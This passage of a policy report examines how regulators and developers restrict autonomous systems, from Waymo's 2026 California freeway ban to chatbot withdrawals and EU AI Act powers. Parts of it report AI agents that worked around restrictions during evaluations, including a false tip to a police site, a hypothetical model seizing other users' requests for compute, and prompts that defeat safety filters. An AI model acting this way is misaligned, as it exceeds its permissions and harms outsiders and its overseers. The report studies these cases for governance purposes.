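The calculation leaves out some of what worried the authorities in Wuhan, such as stranded passengers and an ambulance stuck behind a row of stopped cars. It also assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which a regulator would need to check for each company. Apollo Go has driven more than 240 million kilometers without anyone at the wheel, according to FintecDaily, but without comparable crash figures a regulator cannot tell from that distance how much safety a freeze gives up. If the cars are no safer than human drivers, delay causes no additional injuries,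 and waiting is much easier to justify.

A short freeze is easiest to defend while nobody knows the cause. In the first weeks, officials may not be able to tell whether p is 10% or 90%, and stopping new permits is less disruptive than taking working cars off the road. Once the investigation has identified the fault, they can lift the freeze for companies that don't share it. If the problem was a lost connection, a company could disconnect a group of its cars from the cloud on a closed course and show that they clear the road. China's city-by-city assessments might include such a test, but China has not published the criteria.

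Keeping the cause secret undermines this justification. Pony.ai and WeRide could not use the freeze to check their own systems for Baidu's fault if they did not know what it was. Even a short technical notice, with commercial details removed, would have made the three months of lost growth more useful.

An industry-wide freeze also weakens the incentive to prevent failures. A company that pays for a backup connection is halted along with those that don't, so it gains less from the investment. Some companies might press careless rivals to improve, since a rival's failure can now halt them too, but they would need to see how the rival's system works, and competitors rarely can.

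A permit freeze also hurts newcomers more than established companies, because a newcomer earns nothing until it gets its first permit, while an established company can keep earning from its current fleet. Apollo Go, China's largest robotaxi provider, lost its Wuhan service for four months, but the freeze kept competitors from expanding in the meantime. Apollo Go could also grow abroad, where China's permits did not apply, and in June it began a test project in Switzerland with the bus operator PostBus.

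Texas could not easily copy China's measure. The state's department must approve every complete application, and it can restrict an existing company only after finding a particular vehicle unsafe. This protects careful companies from being restricted because of a rival's breakdown. But if a second company's cars had the same weakness, the department would have to wait until it could show that they had caused a serious injury or were likely to.

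## December 2025 to December 2026: Waymo is barred from California's freeways

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, a count city officials took from the company's data (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA reported that at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One dispatcher who called Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*).

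SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, about 4% of the stops. If California's 2026 rules on reporting immobilizations had applied in December, Waymo would have reported the 63 retrievals and left out about 1,530 stops that ended when the cars moved on by themselves. A company must also state whether an immobilized car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of its cars stopped at once. But the car that delayed the ambulance would not appear in the reports if it later drove away without help.

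According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had learned of earlier immobilizations only from social media and the news. It took no known formal action over the blackout, and it did not yet have its intermediate powers. Waymo updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center objected to treating the blackout as rare, since "California loses power all the time." Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill could show how many stalled cars the company can clear in an hour.

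Stalled Waymos caused trouble again on July 4, 2026, when they probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked state regulators to write rules for robotaxis during large events and emergencies (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). By then Waymo also had a separate problem on freeways, which led to the first known use of California's new powers.

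### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo began selling freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, after more than a year of freeway trips for employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026) reported that freeways connect riders to airports and shorten trips along the peninsula south of San Francisco, which had taken 45 minutes or more on surface streets.

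| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or work zones | Response | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo changed its procedures | Waymo |
| May 18 | 7, in the Bay Area | Freeway pause from May 19, then a recall | Waymo |
| October 1 to November 6 | At least 8 | Software change on November 6 | Waymo |
| Early November | 3 | Ban on driverless freeway operation from November 11 | California DMV |

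NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking a closed lane. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger wrote that his car went through cones and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless." According to SFist (2026), he also posted a video showing a remote operator taking over before the trouble began. The recall report attributes the incidents to the driving system and does not discuss a remote operator's part in them.

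Waymo said its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, SFist reported. From April 11 to May 18 that would be about 380,000 passages, or one failure in roughly 29,000. But all the failures happened on freeways, and Waymo's figure does not separate freeways from city streets. If 1% of the passages were on freeways, about one in 290 freeway passages failed.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake at the same closure, so it is unsafe to treat the 13 incidents as independent events, as a sequential test would. As a simple safeguard, a company that notices the first car in a closed lane can route the rest of its fleet elsewhere.

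### Who imposed the earlier restrictions

When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, it said the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The DMV did not say who had imposed those restrictions, but the recall report shows that Waymo's own Field Safety Committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the causes. Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026) dates the public announcement to May 21. Waymo said it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and notified state and federal regulators, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026).

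The DMV had been able to order such a restriction since April 28. Waymo acted within a day, probably faster than the department could have investigated, and its pause covered every state. But because the pause was voluntary, Waymo also set the conditions for ending it.

Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and the company filed it on June 17 for 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognizing freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

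Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Public freeway rides resumed a month later, starting in Phoenix on July 29, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

The recall report lists what the new software does but gives no test results, such as how many closures the cars had handled correctly before passengers returned. Waymo said it was resuming freeway service across its entire area, "including areas with construction," Gizmodo reported. The company could have kept passengers away from stretches with planned work for another month or two while cars with safety drivers tested the software there. The recall did not require this, since it dealt with the defect and left Waymo to decide where the cars could drive. The return to freeways ended Waymo's voluntary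 restriction, although Barmann describes it as the end of a six-week recall.

### The order of November 11

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a later federal recall report that lists at least eight incursions between October 1 and November 6, involving both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. On November 6, the company changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

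The DMV based its order on two events. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all lanes to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

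The date of the Route 101 incident is uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives November 5, the day before the software change. KQED reported on November 17 that it happened "last week," which would put it after the change and fit Wilkins' account of three cars. If the earlier date is right, the DMV was responding to the failure of the summer's fix, but if the later one is right, a second fix had failed within days.

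The order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. The Associated Press reported that it bars Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways." It applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV found an imminent hazard because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present." Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets. It can also test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and it planned to do so (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

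To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within the cars' operational design domain. That last category is much wider than the incidents behind the order. Under California's rules, Waymo could object if the DMV kept the ban because of an unrelated weakness. The department has not set a deadline for its review or published how many closures the cars must pass.

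Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," according to Potter. It also paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's exit condition does not apply in those markets, so Waymo was able to return to freeways first in Phoenix, in July, while the DMV was still reviewing its evidence.

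### The recalls that followed

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One covers the closed freeway lanes, and the other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for that recall on November 6, but it was still working on the fix for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane fix was still not available on November 30 and puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

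California's DMV can act immediately when a driving system is under an open federal recall, so it now has a second legal basis for restricting the fleet. It has little reason to use that power on city streets, because the freeway ban already keeps driverless cars away from the closed lanes.

In a separate federal inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to make Waymo's cars wait for stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, the cars committed most of the school bus violations after the company had reported that the fix was in place. Two kinds of fault have now persisted after an update, so the DMV has reason to treat a statement that every car has the new software as weak evidence that the problem is gone.

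### Why a freeway ban and not a smaller fleet

The freeway ban deals with the fault more directly than halving Waymo's fleet would have. Halving the fleet would have removed cars from city streets, where this fault doesn't arise, and the remaining cars could still have entered closed freeway lanes.

The DMV had good reason to close whole freeways to Waymo, rather than only the stretches with planned construction, at least until it knew why the earlier measures had failed. Waymo had already tried something similar to a narrower ban in June, when it changed its procedures to identify planned closures, and the incursions still resumed. A narrower ban would also not have covered the Highway 280 incident, since police can start a traffic break anywhere.

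The ban should also give the DMV better data on Waymo's freeway driving in California than it had when the cars carried passengers. During the ban, that driving is limited to supervised tests, and companies have to report hard braking in tests but not in commercial service.

Waymo and the DMV disagree about whether the incidents were isolated or recurring, and the answer depends partly on how one defines a fault. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, partly because of how the software ranked hazards. An engineer could reasonably treat these as separate defects that need separate repairs, but both pose the same danger to a road worker behind the cones. If the DMV treated each technical cause as a new problem, a company could keep its cars on freeways through a long series of failed fixes.

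Without mileage, the counts do not show whether the June update helped. There were 13 incursions in 38 days in the spring, and about 11 in the six weeks before the ban. Waymo's rate per mile fell by more than half if it drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, but may have risen if it drove fewer than in the spring. The DMV did not need the mileage to conclude that the fix was inadequate, but it would need it to judge whether the next fix works.

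### Twenty-four incursions and no injuries

The order rests on the risk to road workers and does not depend on an injury count, since the DMV can find an imminent hazard before anyone is hurt. Waymo's cars had made about 24 known incursions in spring and autumn without a reported injury. The rule used earlier for miles without a death also works here as an approximation:

95% upper bound on the chance of injury per incursion ≈ 3 ÷ 24 = 12%

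At the autumn rate, about eight more incursions would occur during a 30-day investigation. The chance of at least one severe injury would be 64% if each incursion had a 12% chance of causing one, and 8% if each had a 1% chance. The record is compatible with both the 12% and 1% figures, and it contains less information than 24 independent trials would because the incursions came in clusters.

Waymo's reply about collisions and injuries is therefore relevant but doesn't refute the finding. The DMV's statement also doesn't establish that an injury was likely. It gives no estimate of how close the cars came to workers or how fast they were going. The cars' sensors could supply both measurements, which would be far more useful than waiting for an injury.

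### A good average and a known fault

In earlier disputes, Waymo has cited its safety record, including an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. If that advantage holds, restricting the service sends some riders back to more dangerous cars. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody will attribute ordinary car crashes to the DMV, whereas a video of a robotaxi dodging the police spreads widely. Human drivers also crash into work zones and kill workers. A fair comparison would need the rate at which they do so, but neither Waymo nor the DMV has cited one.

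The first argument for the restriction is that Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, the roads the DMV closed to the company. A fleet with a low overall crash rate can also handle one situation badly, just as a surgeon with excellent results might be dangerous at one operation. The hospital can stop the surgeon from performing that operation and still allow the others.

Freeway driving gives passengers a faster trip, but it also exposes road workers to a risk they did not choose. Unlike most human errors, a software fault can recur across thousands of Waymo's cars because they share the same driving system. When one person drives through cones, other drivers do not become more likely to do the same.

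The argument from averages would be strong against suspending Waymo's entire service, because that would remove all the miles on which the company has shown an advantage. It is weaker against a ban that leaves the city service running and targets a fault the company can repair. But a freeway ban still does some harm, and how much depends on how people travel instead.

### Where the displaced trips go

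Riders who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway can take a slower Waymo trip on city streets or switch to a car with a human driver. Some will take a train or stay home. Curry noted during the first pause that longer rides might put commuters off.

For example, a trip with 10 miles of freeway and 3 miles of city streets becomes 15 miles if the car avoids the freeway. For streets, the table uses the injury crash rates in Waymo's comparison, 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The freeway rates, 0.2 for Waymo without the construction fault and 1.0 for human drivers, are assumptions. They are lower because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile.

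| How the rider travels | Injury crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| Waymo, by freeway | 4 |
| Waymo, on streets only | 10 |
| Human driver, by freeway | 21 |

On these figures, the ban adds 6 injury crashes per million trips if every rider stays with Waymo and 17 if every rider switches to a human driver. Even riders who stay face more than twice the original risk, because the longer route takes them through more intersections. That route also takes more Waymos past pedestrians and cyclists.

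Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If 5% of them used freeways, the California ban and the voluntary pause elsewhere would each week displace 25,000 trips and cause 0.15 to 0.43 more injury crashes. In the autumn there were about 1.8 incursions a week, so the restriction would prevent as many injury crashes as it causes if between 8% and 24% of incursions injured someone. Most of that range is above the 12% upper bound, so on a simple count of injuries the restriction probably does more harm than good.

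The result changes if only serious injuries count. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death. A car that hit a worker on foot at freeway speed would almost certainly injure them seriously or kill them. If 6% of the additional crashes were serious, the restriction would break even when between one in 200 and one in 75 incursions seriously injured someone. Twenty-four incursions without an injury are too few to rule out a risk that small.

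If freeways accounted for 20% of Waymo's trips, the safety lost to the restriction would be four times as large, and between one in 50 and one in 18 incursions would have to cause a serious injury to justify it. Waymo could replace several of these assumptions with data. It knows how many of its trips used freeways, and it has ten weeks of evidence from the May to July pause on how many riders accepted the longer route and how many stopped booking.

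## 2023 to 2026: restricting medical software, chatbots and general-purpose models

California could close the freeways to Waymo because each car is in one place at a time. A chatbot has no separate vehicles to restrict. A single model on a developer's servers can answer millions of people at once, and each may be using it for something different. The closest equivalent of a mile driven is a request, which is one message that a person or program sends to the model. The expected number of incidents is the number of users times the requests per user times the incidents per request.

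A developer can reduce any of these three. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, wrote a guide for developers that borrows its procedures from cybersecurity. It sorts the options into five groups, which a developer can combine:

| Restriction | Examples | Closest robotaxi equivalent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some accounts, or admit only an approved list | Rides for employees only | Shuts out harmless users, and banned ones can open new accounts |
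| Number of requests | Cap the messages per hour, or the total number of users | Fleet cap | Slows heavy users, including legitimate businesses |
| Functions | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, limit how far it acts alone | Lower top speed | Makes the model less useful and blocks some harmless requests |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | Smaller operational design domain | Requires the developer to know what customers are doing |
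| Full withdrawal | Take the model off the market or delete it | Suspension or revocation | Breaks every product built on the model |

### What each limit catches

A cap on requests has the same weakness as a cap on cars, since each remaining request is as risky as before. It also affects people unevenly. Suppose 90% of users send 4 requests a day and 10% send 64, an average of 10. A cap of 20 a day lowers the average to 5.6, a 44% drop, but changes neither usage nor risk for 90% of users.

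This makes a cap useful against harm that requires heavy use of a model. In one of the guide's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit, and users then build agents, programs that let the model work through a long task alone. Some use the agents in a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits. A cap would do little about requests for a suicide method or a pathogen design, because one answer is enough to cause the harm.

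Filters can stop a single answer, but dangerous requests are rare, so most of what a filter blocks may be harmless. For example, if one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of those while blocking 0.1% of the rest, it will block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Many of the harmless requests will come from doctors, chemists or security staff with good reasons to ask.

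Limits on uses are the hardest to enforce, because a developer knows its paying customers but may know little about the people who use those customers' apps. Enforcing a ban on medical advice, for example, depends on identity checks and on data from the companies that run the apps.

Fully withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. They want customers in critical fields to keep a fallback, such as an older model or human staff. They also want contracts to exempt safety shutdowns from guarantees of continuous service, because those guarantees could push a developer to bring a dangerous model back too soon. A company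 that shuts down its model for safety still loses customers to rivals that keep theirs running, and O'Brien and colleagues offer no firm solution to that beyond industry agreements, regulation and financial incentives.

### A trigger that fires late

Software can fail faster than people can respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. The guide therefore accepts automatic triggers for some restrictions. Another of its invented cases shows that the effect of a trigger depends heavily on what it counts.

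In that case, a model starts taking over other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. For an hour about 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. People see only about a tenth of these answers, because other software receives the rest. The company has set the service to shut down for most users when 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory.

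The choice of denominator matters here as much as mileage does for robotaxis. If the 3% refers to all answers, and everyone who sees a bad one marks it, the score is only 1.5% during the first hour and reaches 3% when the share of bad answers has doubled. If the company divided instead by the answers people see, the score would be 15% and the trigger would fire almost immediately.

A very sensitive trigger produces many false alarms, and staff who see many of them start to ignore them. The guide recommends low thresholds for mild steps such as filtering and high ones for a shutdown.

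### Why nobody can recall open weights

All five groups of restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the developer. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

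A developer can't block users, filter answers or install repairs on copies of a model that it doesn't control. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous function can keep the old one and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Car recalls work better partly because owners usually want the repair. Stolen weights are as hard to get back as published ones.

Open weights can also make a closed model harder to protect. In the guide's hypothetical scenario, a company's weights leak and people use the model to find prompts that defeat the filters on a competitor's stronger system. The competitor then withdraws its model even from approved customers, because attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

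Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which is in data centers. Cloud companies could check who rents it and shut down a harmful service, but they could not stop someone running a copy at home. The guide acknowledges good reasons for giving outsiders more than superficial access, such as research on a model's risks, and recommends looking for ways to do so without releasing the weights. The developer of an open model has to decide on restrictions before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

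### Medical devices: recalls that leave the product in place

American medical regulators have restricted AI products far more often than chatbot regulators have. Manufacturers start most recalls, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order one when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update or new instructions, so a hospital may be able to keep using the device for fewer purposes while the manufacturer fixes it.

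Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization, and the researchers link early recalls to a lack of clinical testing before the devices went on sale.

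Many of the devices were new and had little time to be recalled late, which lowers the 6.3% and raises the share of recalls that came early. A recall of an AI-enabled device can also involve a fault in ordinary hardware. The counts don't include how many patients each device had examined, so they can't be used to compare the risk per use of recalled devices with that of devices that stayed on the market. Still, if faults often appear in the first year, regulators could reasonably limit a new device to a few hospitals during that time, much as California let Cruise run a night service before a full one.

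### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. The authority opened an investigation and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026). OpenAI maintained that it complied with European privacy law, but it blocked access from Italy. The order was formally about data, but in practice it was a national withdrawal because a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type.

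On April 11 the authority set conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, including for training
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
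- let people have false statements about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
- ask returning Italian users their age, and propose a stronger age check by May 31

OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after about four weeks, while the investigation continued. Anyone could check most of these conditions by opening the website, because they concerned notices and forms. Outsiders can't do the same when California's DMV decides that a company's data is satisfactory. OpenAI did not have to lower the model's rate of false statements, which would have been much harder to measure. The authority accepted deletion instead of correction because OpenAI could not reliably correct what the model had learned.

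People can also get around a national block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found from search and network data that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks after the order. This is a limited problem for a privacy order, since the people who evade it choose to hand over their data, but it matters more when the users harm someone else.

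### Grok and the images of other people

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on January 11.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8. It found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Relying on reports protects victims poorly because an image may spread widely before anyone reports it, and the person in it may never have used Grok.

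The company first limited the function to subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images and made those people easier to identify, but subscribers could still undress strangers in pictures. In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This addressed the harm much more directly because it restricted what Grok could do rather than who could use it.

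Both governments had blocked the whole chatbot over what it did with images. They had little choice, because a country can tell internet providers to block a service but can't turn off one feature on a foreign company's servers. Only the company can do that, so the blocks served mainly to pressure it to act.

Malaysia restored access on January 23, after its regulator confirmed that X had added safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia restored access conditionally on February 1, after X sent a letter setting out the steps it was taking, and could block Grok again if it found new violations. The authorities could have obtained stronger evidence than a letter by trying a fixed set of forbidden prompts before and after the repair and publishing how often they worked. By the rule used earlier for miles without a death, 300 varied attempts with no forbidden image would put the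 failure rate for that kind of prompt below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Determined users would still look for prompts that the test had missed.

The European Union has since banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), explain that the ban covers both systems built for this purpose and general systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images because their providers lack adequate safeguards. Filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection can count as safeguards if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make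 them sufficiently unlikely. Charging for a subscription would probably not meet that test.

When people get around the safeguards, the law requires the provider to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that published its weights therefore does not have to retrieve every copy, which would be impossible, but this does not help the victims.

### A developer restricts its own tests

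A model can do harm before it reaches any customer. In July 2026, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

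On October 9 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described similar events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

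In the guide's terms, this is a limit on tools. It is narrow, since the company can still test with imitation websites, and it protects outsiders who never agreed to take part in an experiment. But a model may behave differently on an imitation site, so the tests may be less useful for predicting how it will act for customers with real access. As with Waymo's freeway pause in May, the company that imposed the limit can also decide when to lift it.

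### What European law allows now

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages, and amendments in July 2026 postponed several of them. Three of the Act's articles cover restrictions on systems already in use.

| Provision | Who acts | What happens | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
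| Article 79 | A national authority | Orders a correction, withdrawal or recall, then restricts or prohibits the system if the company does too little | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 93 | The European Commission | Requests that a developer fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforced since August 2, 2026 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, will have to act immediately once they have reason to think a system doesn't comply. They will also have to tell distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. This resembles a car maker's duty to report a defect. The later dates come from *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law.

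National authorities can already investigate AI systems and order corrections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* defines the relevant risks as those to health, safety or fundamental rights, a much wider category than the serious bodily injury that Texas requires before it restricts a driverless car. But according to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 79*, the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act and orders a correction if it does not. Most requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so an authority that investigates a harmful hiring system before then will find few rules that the system could have broken. The power is more useful now against banned practices, such as the intimate images, and against breaches of the new transparency rules. For instance, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August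 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must now tell people they are talking to an AI.

The Commission's power covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it "request" measures where necessary and appropriate. A company that ignores the Commission can be fined, although the wording resembles the DMV's request to Cruise in 2023. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million.

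Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market, only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model does not repeat that condition. A developer would surely argue that the strongest measure needs at least as much evidence as a milder one, and the phrase "necessary and appropriate" gives that argument some support. Article 93 also sets no deadline for complying and has no emergency procedure like California's for an imminent hazard.

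The EU AI Act's most useful feature may be how it treats voluntary steps. The Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting anything. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. This keeps the speed of a voluntary step while preventing the company from dropping it at will. California had no such arrangement for Waymo's freeway pause in May 2026.

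How well the Commission can use these powers depends on its staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The July amendments gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Authorities will also rely on companies to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by outcomes such as a death or serious harm to health.

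It is unclear whether an EU restriction would affect models offered outside the EU. OpenAI turned ChatGPT off in Italy and left it running elsewhere, and a developer could treat the EU the same way. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Some researchers argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for Europe, so European rules need not affect other markets. Others answer that the EU's code of practice for these models asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market costs too much. By that reasoning, a company could easily apply a filter only in the EU, but if it had retrained its model to remove a dangerous ability, it would probably release the retrained version everywhere.

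Few other places can restrict a model. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and almost every public body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings. These jurisdictions also prohibit uses of AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities. A government with such rules mostly has to wait for someone to misuse a model before acting, even if its own testers have already found the dangerous capability.

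### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal regulator that licenses general-purpose models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

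The two bills differ in when the government steps in. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would know less in advance about what could get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can restrict once they are released.

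The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A limit on the growth of AI capability would most resemble the FAA's cap on Boeing's monthly production. Aircraft are easy to count, but an AI regulator would first have to choose a measure of capability. If it used the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, and that length was doubling every four months, a limit of one doubling a year would hold annual growth to twofold instead of eightfold.

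Developers would have reason to improve whatever the measure left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that capability can also grow after release, when people find better prompts or connect an existing model to new tools. A limit on new models would not cover that growth, so the regulator would have to keep retesting the old ones. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the hypothetical pace above, task length would grow about 23-fold in that time.

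### How often anyone restricts an AI system

Popchanovska and colleagues tried to count the ways companies, courts and governments respond when AI goes wrong. They collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the articles and listed every step anyone took after the incident. It found such steps in 6,902 articles. A formatting error removed nine of these, and the model labelled each of the remaining 6,893 with up to five of 32 types of response.

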